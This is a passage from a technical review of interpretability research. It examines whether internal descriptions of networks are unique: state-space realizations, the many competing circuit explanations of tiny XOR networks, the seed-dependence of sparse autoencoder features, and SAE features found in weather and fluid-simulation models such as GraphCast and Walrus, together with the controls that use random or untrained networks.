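The behaviour stays the same because the response $k$ steps after an impulse is $CA^{k-1}B$, and every $T$ in the new version meets a $T^{-1}$ and cancels:

$$\tilde C \tilde A^{k-1} \tilde B = CT\,(T^{-1}A^{k-1}T)\,T^{-1}B = CA^{k-1}B$$

$T$ can stretch and shear the coordinates as well as rotate them, so there are infinitely many versions. Balanced truncation, for example, would turn the two memories by about 21 degrees. But each version can be translated exactly into any other. *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems* extends this to a class of nonlinear systems with very smooth equations. That class excludes systems that use functions with a kink, such as the one that sets negative values to zero.

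Kalman asked which of the many possible realisations "is the actual system that we are dealing with". Input-output data can't determine this. He regarded the internal state as an abstract quantity that nobody can measure directly, but we can measure it in a trained network.

### What the weights settle

We can read every weight and activation of a network, so we know which version the computer runs, but this doesn't fully settle which description is correct. In state-space models, for example, designers often make $A$ diagonal so that the computer can update each variable separately, which is faster. Such a model runs the version with independent memories only because of that choice.

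Nonlinear functions do more to narrow the choice of description. Most of them act on each activation separately, so a rotation before the function and the opposite rotation after it don't cancel, as the descrambled sum-and-difference network showed. If a nonlinear function follows the two memories, we can still use $p$ and $q$, but the nonlinear step then mixes them and is harder to write down. The order of the units remains arbitrary, as it was in DEERNet. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that if the function sets negative values to zero, we can also multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number without changing what the network computes.

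The coordinates that a nonlinear function singles out are not always the ones that make the network easy to understand. In the two-unit integrator, for example, the stored position was the sum of the two activations. In some parts of a network, no coordinates are singled out at all. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and the neighbouring weights can be adjusted to compensate for almost any rotation of that list.

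We can't use interventions to decide between the two-memory description and the loop description either. Silencing $q$ at every step is the same as repeatedly replacing both memories with their average, so both descriptions predict the same outcome once we translate the experiment. We can use interventions to reject a description that matches the outputs but does not translate the internal state, and to find which directions later layers use. If a later unit switches on whenever $h_1$ passes a threshold, regardless of $h_2$, we have a good reason to describe the network in terms of $h_1$.

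### Counting explanations of tiny networks

The competing descriptions so far can be translated into each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify an algorithm made of logic gates and the location of each gate in the network.

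They searched in both of the usual ways, one of which starts from the network. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to label each sub-network's units with logic gates consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

One unit can have several labels because the label depends on how large an activation has to be to count as "on". Shagrir's electronic gate computed both AND and OR for the same reason.

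The other kind of search starts from an algorithm. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse". Méloux and colleagues took two candidates and looked for groups of units that could hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

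They then trained many networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the search that starts from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 with the search that starts from algorithms. The larger counts are underestimates, because the researchers only tested sub-networks that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had just one explanation from the sub-network search, and fewer than 2% had just one from the algorithm search. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that each performed the same function as those layers.

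These numbers partly reflect how lenient the criteria are. A sub-network may compute XOR after we delete everything else, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. If two sub-networks can each compute XOR alone, the right explanation may be that the network contains both and combines their results. XOR also has only four different inputs, apart from a little noise, so there is very little to explain about each unit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A denoiser with a thousand outputs should constrain its explanations far more, but it also has far more units, which may allow more of them. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

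Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. If we want to predict and control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. If we want the one true mechanism, the current criteria are too weak. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because more than one candidate remained when they did this in their experiments, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for the whole internal state and justify whatever it leaves out.

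They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable, and compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's with identical predictions. The comparison fits the two memories and the loop better than it fits XOR. Physicists don't have to choose a formulation because they can translate Lagrange's equations into Hamilton's, but there may be no such translation between two explanations that place the same gate in different units.

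### Features that depend on the random seed

A sparse autoencoder also defines coordinates for a layer, by requiring that few features be active at once. If this requirement determined a single correct set of features, training would produce the same set whatever the random seed.

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features when only the random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Both were TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose matched the features in pairs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of up to 46 degrees. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of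 the features appeared in only one SAE. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, but its SAEs were smaller and of an older type.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

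In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 96 seeds on a layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Of the 16,384 features in a TopK SAE, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

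An older type of SAE, which penalises the total size of the activations instead of fixing the number of active features, was much more consistent. At a similar number of active features, 81% of its features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Consistency doesn't make features correct, since a rule can pick the same wrong coordinates every time, but inconsistency is more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, although automatically written descriptions of the features still scored well.

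They suspect that many unstable features result from the same freedom as in the two-memory system. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because points in a plane can be described as sums of a few arrows in many ways. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same part of the activation space.

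The evidence from GPT-2 is less striking than the artificial example. GPT-2's unstable features occupy the equivalent of about 60% of its 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average vector. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Looking for what coordinates can't change

Rotating the two memories changed almost everything about the description except the eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, try to find such invariants in language models. Since these are nonlinear, they have no table $A$ to begin with, so Dhor and Chen use the Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of a system change instead of how its state changes. If $F$ takes the state $h$ to the next state and $\psi$ is any measurement of the state, then

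$$(\mathcal K\psi)(h) = \psi(F(h))$$

In words, the operator turns a measurement into a forecast of that measurement one step later. It is linear even if $F$ is not, because the forecast of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their forecasts. Here is a small nonlinear system:

$$h_1 \to 0.9\,h_1, \qquad h_2 \to 0.5\,h_2 + h_1^2$$

If we measure $h_1$, $h_2$ and also $h_1^2$, the square becomes $0.81\,h_1^2$ at the next step. Each new measurement is then a weighted sum of the old ones, and the nonlinear system in two variables has become a linear system in three:

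$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table's eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The table is exact only because the list of measurements is closed, meaning that one step never produces a measurement outside the list. Without $h_1^2$ on the list, no table would be exact.

Dhor and Chen treat the layers of a language model as steps in time. The state is the residual stream at one word, and the input at each step is what attention brings in from other words. They prove that for a closed list of measurements, $A$ is unique up to a change of coordinates, so its eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates. If the data are varied enough, the eigenvalues estimated from $M$ samples approach the true ones with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, and no method can improve on this rate.

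The eigenvalues depend on both the network and the chosen list of measurements. Nobody has a closed list for real language models. Dhor and Chen used combinations of activations and random wave-shaped functions, which are only approximately closed, and they acknowledge that more data won't remove the resulting error.

Dhor and Chen tested the theory on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. The true eigenvalues are unknown, so they split the data in two, estimated the eigenvalues from each half, and measured the largest disagreement. In the table, the middle column follows from the measured rates of convergence. The last column concerns the input from attention, which depends partly on the state. They repeated the analysis after removing the part of the input that the state predicts, and compared the change in the eigenvalues with the disagreement between the halves.

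| Model | Extra data needed to halve the disagreement (theory: 4 times) | Change after adjusting the input, as a multiple of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | about 11 times | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 8 times | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 4 times | 5.2 |

The estimates converge at the predicted rate for Qwen3-8B, although its median disagreement fell more slowly than its largest, and they converge more slowly for the other models. But two halves of the same data share any error that comes from the list of measurements, so their agreement doesn't show that the eigenvalues are right. The adjustment to the input, which depends on the analyst's judgement, also changes the answer far more than sampling does.

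Another check failed outright. Dhor and Chen had proposed that matching eigenvalues would show that two models share the same internal dynamics. They compared three copies of Pythia-160M, trained on the same data from different seeds, at three depths. By this test, all nine pairs were different. The copies may in fact compute differently, but Dhor and Chen blame the method, because they had to build a separate list of measurements for each model. The copies still tended to be more alike than models from different families.

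### Identifiable but not legible?

Each eigenvalue comes with a direction, called a mode, and modes might serve as the parts of an explanation. Dhor and Chen tested this on a closely studied task in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Dhor and Chen removed directions from the activations at layer 9 and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. Removing eight modes eliminated 25% of the preference, while removing the eight strongest principal components eliminated 60%. With 32 directions of each kind, the figures were 41% and 67%. Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%.

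The choice of modes wasn't reproducible either. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 most influential modes from independent samples of data, the median agreement between selections was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same subspace. So the eigenvalues can stabilize while the parts a researcher would name keep changing.

They also prove that modes and principal components can coincide only if the modes are at right angles, and the modes were not at right angles in any of the three models. They conclude from this proof and the experiments that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object".

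The theorem is correct but supports a narrower claim. The modes of the two-memory system, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are at right angles, yet when we feed the system random noise, the principal components of its state are rotated 21 degrees from the modes. Modes and principal components therefore usually differ, even where the theorem doesn't require it. But principal components are identifiable too, because they follow from the covariance of the activations, which anyone can estimate from enough data. The experiment showed that principal components have more influence on one behaviour at one layer. It didn't measure legibility, since nobody tried to interpret either set of directions. The advantage of principal components in predicting the state of later layers also shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, on a scale where the best possible choice of directions scores 0 and a random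 one scores 1.

Dhor and Chen's account of SAEs has a similar gap. They argue that SAE features vary between seeds because each SAE is trained on one layer in isolation, with no requirement that its features be closed under the next layer's computation. But the older type of SAE also lacks this requirement, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it very consistent. When Dhor and Chen added a penalty that encourages closure, the disagreement between eigenvalues fell by 41%, but the average similarity of features across seeds also fell, from 0.53 to 0.43. This result supports their conclusion better than the theorem does, because the features became less reproducible even as the eigenvalues became more so.

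### Choosing what to report

A cautious researcher could report only properties that don't depend on the choice of coordinates, such as the transfer function, the eigenvalues and the Hankel singular values. But these properties don't describe the system's internal parts, and the eigenvalues alone don't even determine its behaviour. If the output of the two-memory system were $h_1 - h_2$ instead of $h_1 + h_2$, the eigenvalues would still be 0.9 and 0.5, but the response to an impulse would begin 0, 0.4, 0.56, rising before it fades.

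Choosing coordinates for a purpose is usually more helpful. As De Schutter notes, different properties stand out in different realisations. If we want to know how long the system remembers an input, we should describe it as two memories. If we want to shrink it, balanced coordinates show what to drop. The researcher then has to say which properties come from the choice of coordinates. Amey and colleagues chose coordinates that made DEERNet's hidden signals smooth, so the smoothness they saw was not a discovery about DEERNet.

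Accepting several explanations is harmless when we can translate one into another, as with the two memories and the loop, but not when they predict different results for the same experiment. Suppose one explanation of an XOR network places an essential gate in a certain unit, and another omits that unit as irrelevant. Both may reproduce every output, but they predict different results if we change that unit's activation while the rest of the network keeps running. We can test these predictions by making that change.

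## Do sparse autoencoders find real parts of scientific models?

Nobody has an independent list of a language model's concepts, so researchers usually judge SAE features by whether a description fits them. Scientific models allow stricter checks, since meteorologists record where every tropical cyclone is and physicists can calculate how strongly a simulated fluid is rotating. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu and Liu, 2025) introduced SAEs for surrogates that calculate a flow on an irregular mesh, and several groups have since trained SAEs on weather models and other networks.

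### One dictionary for the whole map

GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a mesh of 40,962 points, called nodes, spread over the globe. Each of its 16 processing layers produces 512 activations at every node. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette apply the same SAE to each node separately. If $v_i$ is the list of activations at node $i$, then

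$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(v_i - b)\right), \qquad \hat v_i = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha_i + b$$

The table $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the 512 activations into 4,096 feature values. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat v_i$ is the sum of the 32 active directions, each multiplied by its feature value, plus a constant list $b$. Since all nodes share one dictionary, each feature has a value at every node, and we can draw these values as a map.

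Each node can have at most 32 active features. A feature can be active over the whole globe, but it then takes up one of the 32 places at every node. The limit therefore suits cyclones, which are absent from almost every node, better than temperature, which air has everywhere and which GraphCast handles at 37 heights.

Waves are even harder for an SAE to represent. Suppose two activations follow a passing wave as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the wave's phase. The activations then move around a circle, and the shortest description is a size and an angle. Feature values in these SAEs are normally not negative, so no single feature can follow a whole cycle. If only one feature may be active at a time, the SAE has to divide the circle into arcs, with one feature for each. With eight evenly spaced features, the largest error is 38% of the wave's size, and with 32 it is 10%.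 A larger dictionary therefore cuts the same wave into more pieces. Each piece looks like a distinct feature that is occasionally active, although the network is only rotating a pair of numbers.

*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* takes this problem seriously. Its surrogate predicts the flow past a cylinder, where vortices break away from alternate sides. Such surrogates can predict the right vortices at slightly the wrong times. The researchers looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, and rotated each pair by an angle $\varphi$:

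$$a_{\text{new}} = a\cos\varphi - b\sin\varphi, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = a\sin\varphi + b\cos\varphi$$

If $a = \cos\theta$ and $b = \sin\theta$, the new values are $\cos(\theta+\varphi)$ and $\sin(\theta+\varphi)$, so the wave moves forward in its cycle and keeps its size. Doubling $a$ alone would turn the circle that $(a, b)$ traces into an ellipse. The researchers tried to shift the flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle.

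| Method | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of SAE features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw activations | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to single SAE features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying single SAE features | −118.6% (error rose) |
| Fixing single SAE features at constant values | −494.1% (error rose) |

Rotation clearly works better than changing features one at a time, but the advantage of SAE features over principal components is less certain. The SAE's 1,024 features offer about half a million possible pairs, while 128 principal components offer about 8,000. The settings for each method were also chosen on the same flow used for the final test. Even the best result was modest, with a remaining error of 0.99, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere.

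The SAE wasn't very sparse, either. About 12% of its features were active at a time, or roughly 127, almost as many as the 128 activations they describe. The SAEs in *PhysSAE* use about 170 active features for a layer of 128 units. GraphCast's SAE is much more compact, with 32 features for 512 activations.

### Cyclones, sea ice and the grid

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on forty years of weather data, recorded every six hours, and trained SAEs on the 2.4 billion activation vectors from layer 8. Many features follow daily or yearly cycles. One becomes active over deserts as they heat up, and another over rainforests during the daytime.

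Two features track the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic, although ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but acknowledge they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast receives the air temperature near the surface, which is much lower over ice than over open water, so a feature for very cold air over the sea would look almost the same on a map.

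To find cyclones, they used a public set of maps that marks the area of each storm, and gave each feature its own probe with no other input. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged nodes that really lie in a cyclone, with recall $R$, the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

About one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a probe that flagged every node would score 0.0002. The best feature scored 0.48, while the best single activation scored 0.01. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins and followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

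This gap shows that GraphCast has no single unit for cyclones, which we would expect if it represents concepts as directions. But an SAE may not be the best way to find the direction. A probe that combined all 512 activations would be a fairer comparison, and so would a simple rule based on low pressure and strong winds.

The SAE's advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The best single activation scored 0.30, higher than one of the SAEs. For blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place for days and stalls the weather around it, no feature scored above 0.1. Blocking is partly defined by how long it lasts, and GraphCast's input covers only two moments six hours apart, so the concept may be of little use to the model.

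Other features follow the mesh instead of the weather. GraphCast's mesh is made from a solid with twenty triangular faces by repeatedly splitting each triangle into four. Nodes from the early stages have extra long-range connections, and some features are active mainly on those nodes. MacMillan and Ouellette call these grid-locked features spurious. They are spurious as descriptions of the atmosphere, but they are also the clearest case of an SAE finding part of the network itself, because nothing in the atmosphere has this pattern.

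MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, so these cycles can come from the weather data alone. They then compared maps of the twenty most active features from each network, but only by eye. The trained network's features looked more like weather, while the random network's mostly marked particular regions of the globe. They don't report the random network's best F1 for cyclones, which would be the important number.

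### Making a hurricane stronger

To find out whether GraphCast's forecast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature while the model was running. They multiplied its value by $1+\gamma$ and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the change to the activations was simply

$$v_i \;\to\; v_i + \gamma\,\alpha_{i,c}\,w_c$$

where $\alpha_{i,c}$ is the cyclone feature's value at node $i$ and $w_c$ is its direction. Nothing changes at nodes where the feature is inactive, so this can strengthen or weaken a storm but can't create one directly.

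They ran a ten-day GraphCast forecast from the weather of 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly, and made the same change at each of the 40 steps. They set $\gamma$ to 0 and to plus or minus 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Larger values of $\gamma$ produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre. Except at +0.5, the storm kept roughly its original path and died out over land. At +0.5 it grew out of control and became physically impossible. The change probably compounded, since a stronger storm would activate the feature more at the next step, and the researchers would then amplify it again. Other cyclones responded in a similar way.

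They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Air should not appear or disappear, and the pressure difference across a layer of air should match the layer's weight. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pressure should also balance the wind:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

The left side is the inward push, given by the slope of a surface of equal pressure at height $Z$. On the right, $v$ is the wind speed around the eye, $r$ is the distance from the eye, and $f$ is the effect of the Earth's rotation. If a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the eye at Ida's latitude, becomes 10% faster, the slope must become about 20% steeper. At moderate settings, the altered storms kept this balance, and the other two laws also largely held.

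The experiment shows that later layers use this direction to compute storm strength. The balance checks are weaker evidence that the feature contains a full concept of a hurricane. GraphCast's eight layers after the change all learned from weather in which wind and pressure nearly always balance. In Hakim and Masanam's experiments, Pangu-Weather's winds quickly adjusted to a low that was far out of balance. GraphCast might make a similar adjustment after any change that strengthens a vortex, as MacMillan and Ouellette themselves note. Comparing this feature with others, rescaled to change the forecast by the same total amount, would show how much of the effect is specific to it.

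### Five seeds and sixteen layers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained SAEs with five random seeds on every layer of GraphCast and tested them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At layer 8, every seed produced a cyclone feature, but the best feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across seeds. Even the best feature matched Hurricane Dorian poorly while the storm was forming. It reached an F1 of 0.846 near the storm's peak and faded before the storm did.

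They also asked how many features carry information about each property of a cyclone. They gave every feature a score for the property, converted the scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to one, and calculated an effective number of features:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$N$ is 4 if four features have equal shares and 1 if one feature has everything. In one of the SAEs for layer 8, the effective number was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pattern of pressure around the storm, and 703 for intensity. The figure for intensity probably means little, because a feature scores well if its strength is usually close to the storm's intensity on a common scale. A feature with the same moderate value in every storm would therefore score well without tracking intensity.

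In their most interesting test, Liu and colleagues took the best position feature from each layer and compared its map with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later, which is how far ahead GraphCast predicts. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, they matched the later position better. The pressure pattern showed the same change one layer further on. The result is more convincing because the researchers had chosen each feature for its match with the present. If the features only passed on the structure of the input, they should match the present in every layer.

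The SAEs still leave out much of the computation that moves the storm. GraphCast's nodes exchange information through 327,660 connections, which have activations of their own. Neither study analysed these activations, partly because storing them would take about ten times as much space.

### Features that come and go in Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald got less encouraging results from Walrus. They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on layer 20 of 40, again with 32 active at each position. Their test case was shear flow, in which neighbouring streams of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. To sort through so many features, they used enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in the fluid:

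$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx$$

where $\omega$ is the vorticity, or local spin. For each feature, they added up its values over the whole fluid at each time step and compared the resulting curve with the enstrophy. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85.

To estimate what chance would produce, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time and repeated the comparison. Only 1% of the shuffled correlations were above 0.30, compared with about a tenth of the real ones (6%, according to one graph's caption). They conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the important features.

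The threshold is probably too low. Enstrophy changes gradually over a simulation, as do many other quantities. Any two quantities that both rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1, even if they are unrelated. Shuffling removes the gradual change, so the shuffled curves are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* rejects shuffling for a similar reason, because every smooth quantity in its data passed the test. A harder comparison would use the enstrophy curve from a different simulation.

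Maps of the features were also hard to interpret. Some features stayed on one side of the boundary between two streams, and others filled the space between boundaries. Early on, several features marked the same kinds of region in two simulations with different viscosities, but the similarity disappeared later. A feature could also change its role completely from one snapshot to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say the features may not match standard physical quantities cleanly because of the SAE or because the analysis covered only one layer, and not necessarily because of Walrus. If the SAE cuts moving patterns into pieces, as in the wave example, features would come and go even if Walrus represented the flow in a regular way.

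### Dictionaries with other assumptions

Ordinary SAEs may be too simple for physics. In most of them, a feature stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) argues that weather often behaves differently, since a heatwave may set in suddenly or level off. Cheon's KAN-SAE therefore learns a separate curve for each feature. It was tested on SONNY, a small weather model, with 1,024 features for 384 activations.

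KAN-SAE used 975 of its features, compared with 566 for an ordinary SAE, but explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (84.2% instead of 86.6%). The two counts are not quite comparable, because an ordinary feature counts as used if it is ever active, while a KAN-SAE feature counts if the numbers defining its curve are large enough. One KAN-SAE feature peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record European heatwave, and lay within 2 degrees of the event's centre. The ordinary SAE's best match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For a typhoon in 2018, both SAEs had a feature within 3 degrees.

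Adding the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's activations warmed its 24-hour forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, and by more than 3 °C in parts of France and Spain. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. Cheon interprets this as a continuous scale of heatwave intensity, but adding a small enough amount of any direction changes the forecast proportionally, at a rate given by the Jacobian. Cheon reports no comparison with other directions. Despite the paper's title, KAN-SAE still rebuilds the activations as a sum of fixed directions, so its curves change only when and how strongly each feature is active.

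Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, make a bigger change. Their features are functions that extend over space, and each has a map of where it occurs:

$$\hat x = \sum_c D_c * z_c$$

Here $D_c$ is the shape of feature $c$, $z_c$ is its map, and $*$ is convolution. The SAE computes the convolution by multiplying in the frequency domain, as a Fourier neural operator does. It limits both the number of features in use and the number of places where each one occurs. For example, a wave that repeats every eight samples needs only one feature, whose shape is one period of the wave and whose map has a spike every eight samples. Shifting the wave moves the spikes but doesn't change the shape.

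The GraphCast SAE also produces a map for each feature, but its features cover one node at a time, so it can't represent a shape that spans several nodes. Tolooshams and colleagues found that their SAE kept using the same features as a handwritten digit moved across an image, while an ordinary SAE kept switching to new ones. Their method might help with the intermittent features in Walrus, but so far they have tested it only on images, not on the activations of a physics model.

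### What an untrained network can produce

Research on language models gives good reason to demand controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on the randomized models, asked another language model to describe each feature, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when each word received a new random code every time it appeared.

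However, features in the random networks usually responded to one or a few particular words or fragments at every depth, whereas deeper features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and that a random network may preserve this structure. They also consider whether random networks might add such structure themselves.

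In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network, keeping those parts at or near their random starting values and training the rest. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

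One of the restrictions was fairly loose, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction learned in training. When the directions were completely fixed, training could still determine when each feature was active, and checking a description of a feature's activity tests only that.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. They tested four types of SAE on two versions of this data. In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. Three of the types explained 71% of the variance there but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK, the type used for GraphCast and Walrus, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, which suggests that SAEs might miss rare phenomena such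 as cyclones, though GraphCast's SAEs evidently found them.

### The same controls in science

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares learned and random dictionaries on AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images of each ten-metre square of land in 64 numbers. Each number matched a median of 12 out of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while 88% of SAE features matched at most one group, and most matched none. An SAE with a fixed random dictionary had equally narrow features, so the narrowness comes from sparsity, not from anything the SAE learned about the model. The learned dictionary reconstructed the 64 numbers much better, leaving only an eighth as much variance unexplained.

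*PhysSAE* has the most thorough controls. It studies small networks that each represent one solution of an equation as a function of position and time, and compares every result with "null networks", some untrained and others trained on different equations. For the heat equation, whose solution is smooth, no SAE feature matched a physical quantity better than the null networks' features did. Across six test problems, SAE features matched 13 of 25 quantities better than the null networks' features did. The difference from the null networks was much larger for the sharp front in Burgers' equation, a simple model of a shock wave. A probe on the last hidden layer explained 85% of the variation in the front's steepness, while for 95% of the null networks the figure was below 43%.

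They wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new problems, and all five held. One was that the last hidden layer would contain the separate terms of the network's equation. The table shows the results for the diffusion term, which describes how fast the solution smooths out. The null columns give the value that 95% of null networks stay below.

| Equation | Probe on the whole layer ($R^2$) | Null | Best SAE feature (correlation) | Null |
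|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Modified Burgers | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.747 | 0.669 |
| Advection–diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.716 | 0.532 |

This is good evidence that training put the diffusion term into the layer. It is weaker evidence for SAEs, because single features outperformed the null networks by much less than the probe did. The null networks also were not trained to represent the same solution. A network trained to fit the solution from data, without the equation, would show whether the term comes from the equation or only from the shape of the solution.

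Beating the null networks doesn't prove that a network has learned its physics, either. One network's features beat the null on all four quantities even though the network failed to solve its equation, with an error of 98%. The features best matched $x - 30t$, which depends almost entirely on time because $x$ runs from −1 to 1 and $t$ from 0 to 1.

The researchers also removed features from the networks. When they removed a feature that matched a quantity, on average 48–49% of the change in output fell in the fifth of the domain where that quantity was largest, compared with 21–26% for other features that changed the output by the same amount. The GraphCast experiment lacks this kind of control, but the result was partly guaranteed by the networks' structure. In the last hidden layer, removing a feature changes the output exactly in proportion to the feature's own map, so a feature that matches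 a quantity must have its effect where that quantity is large. In earlier layers, the map of the output change can differ from the feature's map, though the two remained similar.

### The model's variables or the weather's?

GraphCast's cyclone feature could be one of the variables the model uses to compute its forecast. The SAE could also have found the feature because cyclones are rare, compact and very different from their surroundings, which would make them easy to pick out of almost any detailed record of the weather. Both could be true, since a model that forecasts cyclones needs information about them. Liu and colleagues add a third possible source, the SAE itself, and say their analysis can't separate the three.

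The evidence from GraphCast suggests that the model plays some role. Rescaling the cyclone feature changes the storm, and features in the deeper layers match the cyclone's future position. This supports the claim that the model uses a cyclone direction, but not that all 4,096 SAE features are the model's own variables. Steering is also possible without an SAE, since Fear and colleagues found directions in Walrus by subtracting average activations. There is little evidence for either reading of Walrus's SAE features. The following controls would help to separate the two readings.

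| Control | Expected result if the feature reflects the weather data | Expected result if GraphCast learned it for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Search for cyclone features in an untrained GraphCast | F1 close to 0.48 | Much lower F1 |
| Train an SAE directly on weather data | An equally good cyclone feature | A worse one, or none |
| Train the same network to reproduce the present weather | Similar features | Different features, especially in deeper layers |
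| Rescale other features that change the forecast by the same amount | Storms change in much the same way | Only cyclone features change storms in this way |

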